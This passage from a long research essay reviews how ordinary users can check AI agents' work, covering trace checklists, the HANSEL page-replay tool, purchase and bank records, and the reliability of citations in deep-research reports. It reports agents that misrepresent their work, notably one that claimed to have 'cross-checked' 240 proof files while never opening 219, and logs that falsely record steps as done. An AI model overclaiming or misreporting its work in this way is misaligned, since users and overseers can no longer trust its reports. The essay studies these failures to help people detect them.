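Norman's problem of level explains the pattern fairly well. Participants knew roughly how they would do the task, so they compared the agent's overall method with their own and saw that the two matched. Like the traveller with the exchange rates, they had no intention at the level of a particular price or tick box, and a summary of the process removed much of the detail that might have prompted them to form one.

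The mere presence of evidence reassured other participants. One mistakenly accepted an answer after noting that the display contained supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Some people did not look at every screenshot when several supported the same point. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that participants in programming tasks did not always deal with a defect even when they had evidence that revealed it.

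A larger experiment found the same trust in plausible plans among people closer to lay users. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju recruited 347 people through Prolific and analysed the results of 248 after exclusions. Most said they had some experience with language models. Participants used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, three of which had a flawed initial plan.

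The clearest case is a request for two currency exchanges. The plan put both into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it missed one of them. Among participants who could not edit the plan, 80% to 89% trusted it to produce a correct outcome, and it never did. The researchers had explained the one-action rule in a tutorial, but someone who had forgotten it would see nothing wrong with the plan. After seeing the execution, 44% to 48% of the same participants distrusted the result. The outcome was evidently easier to judge than the plan, though about half the participants still accepted it.

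He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. Even more participants, up to 97%, trusted the other two flawed plans, but the assistant often succeeded despite the flaws. It paid the credit card bill correctly in 72% to 78% of cases where participants could not edit the plan, so the outcome usually justified their trust in that plan.

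Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when a programming agent followed its plan, its final report tended to match what it had done. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the actual work. The comparison used broad types of action and doesn't show that the agents misreported their results. But it suggests that the tidy sequence of steps in a report is least reliable as a guide for users when the agent has strayed from its plan.

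### A checklist linked to the trace

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. A separate list of assumptions followed. Selecting any item scrolled the trace and screenshots to the relevant place and highlighted it. Another button opened the website.

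The question mark was there because participants had asked for help understanding what the agent had failed to find. Such help matters most when the answer is "none". In one test question, the agent reported that no film with the actress Isabelle Adjani met a list of criteria, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. A user needs to know whether the agent checked and ruled out every film or did not find the right page. One participant in the previous study had praised the specification because it "showed what it seemed to be unable to find", whereas the other summaries conveyed unwarranted confidence.

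Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new display. The researchers balanced the order and the sets of questions, which removed the main weakness of the previous comparison. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per question.

| Measure | Standard trace | New display | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
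| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

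The effect size here is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people found errors faster with the new display. They were 41 seconds faster on average, but both confidence intervals for time include zero, so the display may have made no difference or even slowed people down. The rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers is the only effect in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does. Their average rating rose from between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident to just below "quite confident".

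### Thirteen errors caught either way

The following calculation from the paper's detailed results shows that the display did not help people catch more errors, even though accuracy rose from 73% to 77%.

In each condition, twelve people judged four answers each, for a total of 24 judgements about right answers and 24 about wrong ones. The published accuracies, 72.92% and 77.08%, are 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. For the new display, the paper has no entry for right answers that people rejected, so they accepted all 24. That leaves 13 of the 37 correct judgements, so people must have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers.

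For the standard trace, people who rejected right answers had an average confidence of 1.50, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Two judgements, with confidences of 1 and 2, give exactly these values. People therefore rejected two right answers and accepted 22. Since they made 35 correct judgements in total, they again caught 35 − 22 = 13 wrong answers.

| Judgement | Standard trace | New display |
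| :- | -: | -: |
| Wrong answer caught | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 11 | 11 |
| Right answer accepted | 22 | 24 |
| Right answer rejected | 2 | 0 |

We can test these counts by using them to weight the average times that the paper gives for each kind of judgement:

- Standard trace: (13 × 270.79 + 11 × 251.85 + 22 × 208.39 + 2 × 151.31) / 48 = 232.87 seconds
- New display: (13 × 229.63 + 11 × 234.48 + 24 × 210.71) / 48 = 221.28 seconds

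Both match the published overall averages to the hundredth of a second. The same weights also reproduce the overall confidence averages, 4.17 and 4.60, within rounding.

So the whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people no longer rejected. That has some value, because rejecting a right answer wastes the user's time. But the display was meant to expose errors, and people caught 54% of the wrong answers both with and without it. In both conditions, about a third of the answers they accepted were wrong. That share depends on the researchers' decision to make half the answers wrong, so it does not predict how often users accept errors in daily life.

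The confidence figures are more troubling. With the standard trace, people who accepted a right answer were 1.41 points more confident than people who accepted a wrong one, so feeling unsure about an answer was a useful warning to look again. That warning disappeared with the new display, where people who accepted a right answer were 0.11 points less confident. Each condition had only 11 wrong acceptances, so a replication might find a smaller change.

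The researchers suspect that the green ticks misled participants. They had written the annotations by hand, as a stand-in for software that would generate them, and deliberately followed the agent's own trace. If the trace falsely recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. Participants who relied on the ticks were therefore relying on the agent's assessment of its own work, presented more convincingly. One participant went through the planning steps, requirements and assumptions, found that they all made sense, and so concluded that the results were correct.

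People also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the 12 checked clear-cut parts of the work, such as the arithmetic, and some checked whether the text matched the screenshots, but they missed an error elsewhere. In another museum calculation, for a group visiting the Philadelphia Museum of Art five times, the agent reported a saving of $195 when the correct figure was $265.

The test may have somewhat disadvantaged the new display. Participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which would make the two conditions more alike. They had also never seen the display before, and several found it hard to learn. But as some participants pointed out, few people would redo an agent's work in everyday life, so the 54% may overstate how well people would do with either display.

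### What the display improved and what it left alone

The display made steps easier to find. Participants liked the links and highlights, and one participant found the annotations particularly helpful after struggling to find a small detail on a busy screenshot with the standard trace. The display also improved what the product showed by giving each assumption and unsuccessful search its own line, since these are hard to see in a list of actions.

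It did little about whether steps were *recorded*. The annotations repeated any false statement in the agent's trace, so a cart like the one in the pizza order could have received a green tick. Participants also couldn't tell what the agent had never looked at. "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong," said one, who had to trust that the search was complete. Links to the original websites help users catch false statements, as do the evidence pages in *HANSEL* (2026), an interface for checking web agents, but neither helps users find a better page that the agent missed.

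The effect on whether steps were *interpretable* was mixed. Requirements in plain language made it easier to see what each piece of evidence was for, but the ticks also gave people an interpretation they could adopt without making their own. Participants still found the amount of material overwhelming, which is a bad sign for lay users because these participants worked at a technology firm. In the first study, one participant had said that the program code in the trace could overwhelm people without a background in computer science.

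The remaining condition is that the user can *compare* the step with a standard of their own. The list of requirements helps by breaking a request into parts that the user can compare one at a time. But in the first study, people's standards changed during the task. Some participants added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, and others changed the format they wanted after seeing the first version. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". In Norman's last stage, the user compares the outcome with their *original* goals and intentions, but these people worked out part of what they wanted by looking at the outcome, so a checklist written in advance could not have included it.

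The controlled study could not measure how well the display handles this, because every question had a fixed answer. Participants said the assumptions would be more useful in daily life than in the test. Three disagreed with some assumptions and would have changed them for a task of their own, but the test version did not let them. In the aquarium example, a useful version would let a parent correct "not a Washington resident" and have the agent recalculate the saving. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect people to keep reviewing such work even as models improve, because a better model still won't have access to preferences that the user has not expressed or even formed.

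## Checking the web pages and outside records an agent touched

The green ticks in the last experiment repeated the agent's own account. People can avoid relying on that account by checking material the agent did not write. After a search, they can look at the web pages the agent visited. After a purchase or a message, they can also check the shop's, bank's or email provider's records.

### Reopening the pages behind an answer

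In one run, a web agent gave a wrong answer when asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on the listings site Apartments.com. It applied the student filter and sorted by price, but it searched in Highland Park, a small city inside Detroit. An ordinary source link might not show the wrong location, because it can open the site without the agent's search, filter and sorting.

*HANSEL* describes a system of the same name that reopens the page as the agent left it. Three researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Kookmin University presented it in June 2026. The system works on the log of a finished run:

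1. It converts the log into a uniform list, because different agent programs store their logs in incompatible formats. Each step has four entries: what the agent observed, its reasoning, its action, and the web address where it acted.
2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page visit. If the agent leaves and comes back, that counts as a second visit.
3. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the request, the answer and the grouped log. It selects the visits that a person would need to trace or verify the answer, and copies the exact words to highlight, such as a search term, a filter or a price.
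4. The software repeats the agent's clicks, scrolls and filter choices on each selected page in a live browser window.
5. It highlights the copied words in red and shows the pages side by side, or one at a time with a timeline.

Because the page is live, the student can change "Highland Park" to "Detroit" and see the right listings with the filter and sorting still in place. A screenshot would also reveal the mistake, but the student would have to redo the search to correct it. But a live page may have changed since the run. If the rent differs from what the agent reported, the student can't tell from the page alone whether the agent misread it or the landlord changed it. A screenshot taken during the run is better evidence of what the agent saw.

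To find out how much of a log people need, the researchers analysed 96 runs from two collections of web tasks, AssistantBench and Online-Mind2Web. Two of them independently marked the steps someone would need to trace or verify the answer, then resolved their disagreements. On average, 3.09 of a run's 12.26 steps and 2.20 of the 5.18 pages visited were evidence. Most of the rest was scrolling, loading home pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches. The agents solved only about 40% of the tasks in each collection, so the proportions may differ for today's agents, which make fewer mistakes but take on longer jobs.

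### What the selection leaves out

The researchers then compared the model's selections with their own. Of the pages the model selected, 80.2% were evidence pages (its precision), and it found 86.3% of all the evidence pages (its recall). Based on the published percentages, the model selected 182 of the 211 evidence pages, missed the other 29, and also selected 45 pages that nobody needed.

Reading an unnecessary page takes the user a few seconds, but a missing page can keep them from finding an error. In a calculation like the aquarium one, a parent might see the page with the day prices but not the one with the price of annual passes, then confirm half of the sum and think they had checked all of it. The 29 missing pages affected at most 29 of the 96 answers, or 30%.

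The user also can't tell why a page is missing. One test question asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia, and the agent answered from memory. The researchers point out that the display would then contain no pages, which should make a user suspicious. A display with one page where the user expected two is harder to interpret, because the agent may never have visited the second page or the model may have missed it. The full log would settle the question, but participants in the experiment described below rarely opened it when using HANSEL. They turned to it five times in 46 correct checks, compared with 33 times in 42 correct checks with ordinary source links.

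The system leaves out other pages on purpose, because its instructions tell the model to drop blocked pages and "failed or abandoned branches". Suppose the subagent that converts the traveller's receipts cannot open the central bank's page and takes an exchange rate from a travel blog instead. HANSEL would show the blog and omit the central bank's page. The traveller might distrust the blog, but would not learn that the agent had tried a better source first. Such omissions are not counted as misses in the 86.3% recall figure, because the researchers followed the same rule when they marked the pages.

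This makes sense if the aim is to show where an answer came from, but it removes the kind of remark Norman's first officer would have made.

### Fourteen people and eight answers

The researchers recruited 14 people from a large research university. Seven worked or studied in computing or engineering, and the others in business, economics, law, cognitive science or communication. All had used chatbots, but eight said they did not use agents, and two reported only modest skill with web tasks. The group was therefore closer to lay users than the technology workers who tested Magentic-UI were. The researchers did not report results by field.

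Each participant checked eight answers, four right and four wrong, alternating between HANSEL and a baseline display that showed the answer with ordinary source links. One group started with HANSEL and the other with the baseline, so each question appeared in both displays. Participants could open the full log and search the web with either display. They had five minutes to submit the correct answer, so noticing that the agent was wrong was not enough.

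| Measure | Source links | HANSEL |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| All correct submissions | 42 of 56 (75%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |
| Average time for correct submissions | 168 s | 130 s |
| Effort for correct submissions (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

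The counts in the first three rows come from the published percentages.

Participants were clearly faster with HANSEL. The times in the table cover only the 88 correct submissions, which could mislead us if the display affected speed differently when people answered wrong. But the researchers found almost the same advantage across all 112 submissions, 45 seconds instead of 43 after adjusting for differences between the tasks.

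Screen recordings help explain the saving. With source links, people switched between the answer and a browser, and one repeated the agent's sorting and filtering step by step. With HANSEL, they completed half of the correct checks without leaving the program, compared with 2 of 42 in the baseline. A participant whose first language was not English said pages of text without highlights would take longer to understand or translate.

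It is less clear that HANSEL made people more accurate. Four more correct submissions out of 56 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.29). The published estimate and its standard error give a 95% interval for the odds of a correct submission that runs from about half the baseline's odds to more than seven times those odds. So the experiment can't rule out either some harm or a large benefit.

However, confidence rose by 1.23 points, the same worrying combination as with the linked checklist in the previous section. Some participants used the pages to start their own investigation, but others mainly checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, without examining whether those steps were correct. The published averages do not separate confidence in right submissions from confidence in wrong ones, so we can't tell whether participants were still less confident when they were wrong.

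The display was also well suited to revealing the wrong answers. The agent had opened a forum discussion that did not have the most replies, missed the latest post on a subject, chosen a product that was not the cheapest, or searched for apartments in the wrong city. All four requests named the website to use, so nobody had to judge whether the agent should have looked elsewhere. A question about museum passes even stated that the family lived in Washington State, a fact like the one most people overlooked in the aquarium task. HANSEL probably helps most when the error is visible on a page the agent visited.

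### Agents that buy, book and write to people

Personal agents such as OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse run errands as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot noticing that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The dot checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Reopening pages is less useful for errands. After a purchase, the shop's checkout page usually shows an empty basket. Repeating the click that placed an order could place a second one, though repeating clicks that set a filter is harmless. Users therefore depend more on the questions the product shows them beforehand and the records it keeps.

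OpenAI relies heavily on users approving actions in advance. Its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that users can have ChatGPT ask every time it uses a connected app, let it read without asking but not make changes, or let it carry out low-risk actions automatically. Some apps and accounts also have a setting that allows every supported action. Actions that may require additional review include sending a message, deleting a file, making a purchase and sharing sensitive personal information. Before an action, ChatGPT may show a card that describes the app and the proposed action. The user can decline, allow it once, or in some cases allow future actions without further prompts.

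Permission settings affect what users can check later as well as what they approve. An agent allowed to read a mailbox without asking can go through years of messages, and the user sees no prompt to show that this happened.

Agents differ in the record of past activity they give users. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, describes his first days with a dot, which has a Recent Activity view. All his exchanges with it were in one long conversation that he could not search, so he had to scroll back to find something it had given him earlier in the day. OpenAI says the browsing history and screenshots from its older ChatGPT agent stay in the conversation until the user deletes them.

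OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced in October that another of its products, GPT-6 Pro, could have several agents work on different parts of a task in parallel. Users can follow the agents' progress and open completed tasks to see what each agent did. For the expense report, the traveller could open the currency conversion without reading about the travel policy, but would still have to understand it.

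Undo is the weakest of these protections. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can pause a dot at any time, and the permissions page explains how to disconnect an account. Both controls affect only later actions. The permissions page gives the difficulty of undoing an action as a reason for extra review beforehand, but it describes no command that reverses one. Whether users can undo a purchase or a booking depends mostly on the shop or airline.

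### Records the agent did not write

A shop's order confirmation is much better evidence that an order was placed than the agent's own message. The agent's message can be wrong, like the log that listed an item that wasn't in the pizza cart. The shop's software normally sends a confirmation only if the shop has received an order.

Approving a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user reviews the items, total and card before each purchase, then approves it using a method such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network then issues a token that stands in for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

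Suppose a user asks for wireless headphones under $150 and approves a pair for $139. (The prices in this example are invented.) The user can then compare three records, much as a company's accounts department compares a purchase order with a delivery note and an invoice:

| Records to compare | Error the user could find |
| :- | :- |
| Approval record and order confirmation | The agent ordered two pairs, or a different model |
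| Order confirmation and bank statement | The shop charged $159 instead of $139 |
| All approval records and all card payments | The agent started a subscription that the user never approved |

A lay user can check these records without knowing anything about AI. The shop and the bank write them for ordinary customers, who know where to find them and what the amounts mean. The user can also compare them with the purchase they remember approving, which was one pair of headphones for $139.

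The last comparison in the table can even help show whether the agent did something forbidden. A bank lists every payment from the account, whether or not the agent mentions it, so a user who recognises every line can rule out unapproved payments from that account. But the list doesn't cover the user's other accounts, and a subscription with a free trial won't appear until the first charge.

Outside records also help when an agent's report was true at first but has since become outdated. Constantin notes that fraud systems can flag legitimate purchases by agents, which leads to declined payments or cancellations. An agent might correctly report an order in the morning that is cancelled by evening. The user would learn of the cancellation from the shop or the bank, but not from the agent's original message.

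Some of these records are more independent of the agent than others. An agent that pays with a card can't edit the bank's list of payments, but one with permission to manage a mailbox may be able to delete sent messages and order confirmations. The recipient would still have a copy of a sent message, but the user would need some reason to ask for it. Some errands, such as changing a file on a home computer, involve no outside party that would keep a record. Voorhees wanted his dot to update a script on another of his own computers, and he notes that Meta's Muse can join a private network of such machines.

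An approval record is limited in a different way because it comes from the company that supplies the agent. A digital signature would help in a dispute by exposing any later change to the text, but it would not show that the user had read the screen. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved even a dangerous command.

Norman's comparison of an agent's records to bank records works well while users approve each purchase themselves, but it will work less well if they stop. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to their agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes similar controls for Visa payments, including spending caps, approval thresholds and merchant restrictions.

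A cap of $400 a month on groceries limits the loss, but the user still has nothing to compare a particular $90 order with. The bank's list then becomes more like an agent's log. The problem is greater when the user doesn't know much about what is being bought. Fortune (2026) describes a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy services from web and advertising providers for a launch campaign. The owner could confirm from the invoices that each provider charged the agreed amount and still not know whether the campaign needed them all.

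### Cheaper headphones, a date of birth and a parcel already on its way

Suppose all the records for the headphones agree. The user approved one pair for $139, the shop confirmed one pair for $139, and the bank paid $139. The user can be nearly certain that the purchase took place as approved, but may still have reason to regret it.

Another shop may have offered the same headphones for $119. The user's records can't show this, because they cover only completed purchases. Reopening the pages the agent visited won't show it either if the agent never visited the cheaper shop. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines said it would block them from booking tickets, so an agent may choose the best offer it can buy rather than the best one available. HANSEL would not necessarily show this, since its model drops blocked pages. Lay users often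 know where they would have looked themselves, so a short list of the shops the agent searched and the shops that blocked it would be more useful to them.

Missed opportunities are even harder to notice when an agent acts on its own initiative. If a dot misses that the TV is $300 cheaper, it sends no message and asks for no approval. The user also has no result to check, because they made no specific request.

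The records are also poor evidence of what data the agent disclosed. Suppose it opened a loyalty account with the shop and entered the user's date of birth. The bank would not receive that information, and the order confirmation might not include it. Screenshots of the browser might show the completed form, if the product kept them and the user looked through them. OpenAI's older agent takes screenshots of its browser window, which would probably not show data that an agent sent directly through a connected app.

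Payment tokens are a better solution for card numbers because the agent never has the number, so users don't have to check whether the agent disclosed it. Tokens are harder to use for a delivery address, because the shop needs the address itself. For such data, users depend on a prompt before the agent shares it. The prompt would have to name both the information and the recipient for a lay user to judge whether sharing it is reasonable.

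Even when a record shows a mistake, the user may read it too late to fix it. Suppose the user approved the headphones at 9 a.m., the agent had entered an old delivery address, and the shop dispatched the parcel at noon. The items, total and card that Constantin lists for the approval screen would all have looked right, and a bank statement would never have shown the wrong address. A user who reads the order confirmation at 10 a.m. has two hours to correct the address, but one who reads it that evening only learns where the parcel has gone.

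An email to the wrong person leaves even less time, because the recipient may read it before the sender opens the sent-mail folder. Mistakes in purchases are usually easier to put right. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that existing card protections still apply to eligible disputes, and Constantin gives a defective item as an example. A user who approved a purchase and later found that the address was wrong might have a weaker case. The agent could give the user a better chance of correcting the address by sending it to them right after ordering, along with the shop's deadline for changes.

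## Research reports assembled by subagents and supported by citations

Readers of a research report have no order confirmation or bank statement to check, as they would after a purchase, so they depend on citations, which link sentences in the report to the pages that should support them. Several companies offer "deep research" products that search the web and return a long report with dozens of these links. Citations seem to suit lay users because anyone can open a web page, while few people can read an agent's log.

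### From a question to a cited report

Suppose a homeowner asks whether replacing their gas boiler with an electric heat pump would lower their heating bills. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account from 2025, describes what the company's Research feature does with a question like this. Anthropic does not list what the finished report leaves out, but most of it follows from the design:

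| Step | What happens | What the finished report leaves out |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Plan | The orchestrator, or "lead agent", chooses a strategy and saves it in case the run outgrows the model's working memory | Other ways of dividing up the question |
| Delegation | The lead agent starts several subagents, typically three to five, and gives each a written task, such as finding the price of gas | The wording of each task |
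| Search | The subagents search in parallel, judge what they find and return condensed findings | Pages they rejected and searches that found nothing |
| Synthesis | The lead agent combines the findings, then starts more subagents or finishes the report | Findings it dropped and contradictions between subagents |
| Citation | A separate agent matches the report to the documents and adds the links | Whether a sentence came from the page it links to |

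When an agent adds a link to a sentence that the lead agent has already written, the linked page may agree with the sentence without being its source. The lead agent may have written the sentence from another page or from what the model learned in training.

Anthropic deliberately condenses the findings, which keeps the main conversation short, and the design has other advantages. On Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. The subagents correctly identified the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which the single agent failed to do.

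The disadvantage is that a subagent can research the wrong thing without anyone noticing. In the system Anthropic describes, the lead agent waits for its subagents and can't steer them while they work, and the subagents can't coordinate with each other. In an early version, they received short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. More detailed instructions reduce these errors, but the reader of the report doesn't see the instructions.

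When users complained that agents missed obvious information, Anthropic's engineers couldn't tell from the reports whether the cause was a bad search, a poor source or a failed tool until they added full tracing. A homeowner who has only the report is in a worse position than those engineers.

### What summaries lose between agents

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this passing of information to a game of telephone. They tested three open-source research systems with a similar division of labour on 20 research questions. They sampled up to ten sentences per question from each type of agent, and an AI judge compared each sentence with the material the agent had received. A sentence counted as a mistake if it added something unsupported or dropped a citation it should have kept.

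Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sentences, compared with 47% to 71% for agents that turned several documents into summaries, notes or chapters. The agent that wrote the research notes in Nvidia's AI-Q system did worst, and more than half of its sentences contained something its input did not fully support.

These rates probably overstate the problem in the best commercial products, because AI-Q's note-writer ran on a small model. The judge's verdicts also matched those of human annotators, all graduate students, on only 76% of 50 sentences. In the finished reports, just 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had adequate support for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to the system's internal notes instead of a source that a reader could open.

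When the researchers gave AI-Q's orchestrator raw excerpts instead of the notes, the share of adequately cited sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 questions. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so this is only modest evidence that the summaries made the citations worse.

### Invented links and real pages that don't support the claim

A citation can link to a page that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten commercial systems. When a link was dead, they searched for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and classified the link as stale if they found one and as invented if they didn't. By this test, 3.5% of the links from OpenAI's deep-research product were invented, as were 13.3% of those from Google's.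 The researchers consider their rates conservative, but a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

Invented links are the easiest fault to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links, the share of confirmed broken links in the models' answers fell below 1%. Lay users can also find invented links by clicking on them.

A more common fault is a working link to a real page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on biomedical questions and found that only 0.7% of 4,863 citations had invented identifiers, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim.

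Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found much higher rates in general research reports. They gave 14 models 130 questions, fetched the cited pages and had an AI judge compare them with the claims. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Someone who clicks a link and glances at the headline would therefore usually feel reassured, even though the page often doesn't support the claim.

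The researchers tested two models at different search depths. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers might reasonably expect a report that took longer to be better supported.

The exact rates are uncertain. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so they may have marked some citations as wrong for failing to support claims they weren't meant to cover. AI judges can also be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with an AI judge on 69% of them. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not consider fully supported. Companies have also released newer models since these audits.

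### Accurate sentences and a wrong conclusion

The homeowner's report could avoid both faults and still be wrong. Suppose the subagent that looked up gas prices searched the wrong period. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The report contains three cited sentences:

| Sentence in the report | Does the page support it? | Yearly cost |
| :- | :- | -: |
| A heat pump needs about 4,500 kWh of electricity to replace 15,000 kWh of gas | Yes | |
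| Households paid 28 cents per kWh for electricity in autumn 2026 | Yes | 4,500 × $0.28 = $1,260 |
| Households paid 12 cents per kWh for gas in winter 2022–23 | Yes | 15,000 × $0.12 = $1,800 |

Gas now costs 7 cents, so the boiler costs only $1,050 a year to run. The heat pump would add $210 a year to the bill, although according to the report it would save $540.

Opening the links would not reveal this. It would expose a false claim that gas costs 12 cents today, but the report gives the correct date for that price, so the page matches the report. To find the error, the homeowner has to check coverage, which means asking whether the report used the right evidence for the question and what it left out. The old date is easy to spot in a three-row table, but in a report with 50 citations the two prices may be several pages apart.

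Real agents make similar mistakes. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents on everyday and work questions, describes agents that used current web data even though the question specified an earlier cutoff date. The information was accurate but did not apply to that period.

Coverage can also fail without any error about dates. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, point out that an agent's early findings influence what it searches for next and when it stops. They had two models search for evidence on 200 medical review questions, with a fixed set of studies for each question. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 showing which side it supported and how strongly. When they put supporting studies at the top of the search results instead of opposing ones, the average score of the studies an agent read changed by 0.24. An agent could summarise and cite each of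 those studies faithfully and still give a different impression of the same evidence.

The researchers developed a statistical correction that reduced this effect by 39%, but it requires a list of all the relevant studies and the probability that the agent would open each one, and a reader has neither. Their analysis also shows how far unreachable studies could shift the average. If a share *ρ* of the studies is out of reach and the reachable ones have an average score of *m*, the average for all the studies can lie anywhere from (1 − *ρ*)*m* − *ρ* to (1 − *ρ*)*m* + *ρ*. For example, if the agent can't open a quarter of the studies and the rest average 0.3, the true average is between −0.025 and 0.475, so the complete evidence might even lean slightly the other way.

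In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions to five publicly available deep-research products and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. Between 55% and 95% of the answers were one-sided, depending on the product. The test was lenient, since a single opposing point was enough to pass. But many of the questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", invited a one-sided answer. The results therefore show that the products often follow the slant of a question, but they may be less informative about how the products answer neutral questions.

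A report can also make incomplete work look complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told the user it had "cross-checked" 240 files of mathematical proofs, although it had never opened 219 of them. It missed all three errors the researchers had planted. In another run, an agent stated how many files it had read in full and which groups it had only searched. It also missed two planted errors, but its user knew where to look further.

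### Who opens the sources?

Most people don't open cited sources, at least in ordinary web searches. The Pew Research Center study *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults drawn from a panel designed to represent the population. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. The researchers counted only the first three sources, and many of the searches were probably too trivial to check, so the rate for research reports may be higher.

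Click-through rates appear to be low in AI tools for scientific research. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses logs from such tools and gives average rates of 5.5% for reports that an AI judge rated highly and 3.8% for those it rated poorly. If people clicked mainly out of suspicion, we might expect the opposite pattern.

People also click on few references when they know they are supposed to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to assess answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on at most about 12% of any chatbot's references, and their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

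Opening sources seems to help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults answered difficult factual questions with the help of an AI system that was wrong half the time. When sources were available, 189 of them never opened one. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly in 37.0% of cases where they had opened a source and 24.2% where they had not. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may arise because more careful people were more likely to do so. Even participants who clicked usually answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

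The study also randomly varied whether an answer had sources, which gives a fairer comparison. When an answer is wrong, an explanation seems to weaken the benefit of sources. Sources raised accuracy on wrong answers from 17.2% to 23.1% when the answer came with an explanation, as claims in a research report usually do, and from 21.8% to 31.8% when it didn't.

Links can affect readers who don't open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. References made people trust an AI answer more, and invented references raised trust as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. This unusually direct evidence about lay users suggests that citations reassure them most. However, the experiment measured stated trust, not how well people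 caught errors.

Some claims are hard to judge even for experts who look for evidence. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields and hid test claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four-fifths of the test claims were false or unsupported, so the specialists must have misjudged at least 24% of the false or unsupported ones. They had to search the wider literature, which is harder than comparing a sentence with one page, but a reader checking a report's coverage has to do the same.

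Better displays can make it easier to check a claim against its source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw relevant passages from a source checked AI answers about as well as people who had the full document, and faster. People who saw an AI explanation of whether the source supported the answer were also quick, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes. A passage beside each claim would therefore help the homeowner confirm that the source gives a price of 12 cents, but not discover that the price was out of date.

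### Checking five citations out of fifty

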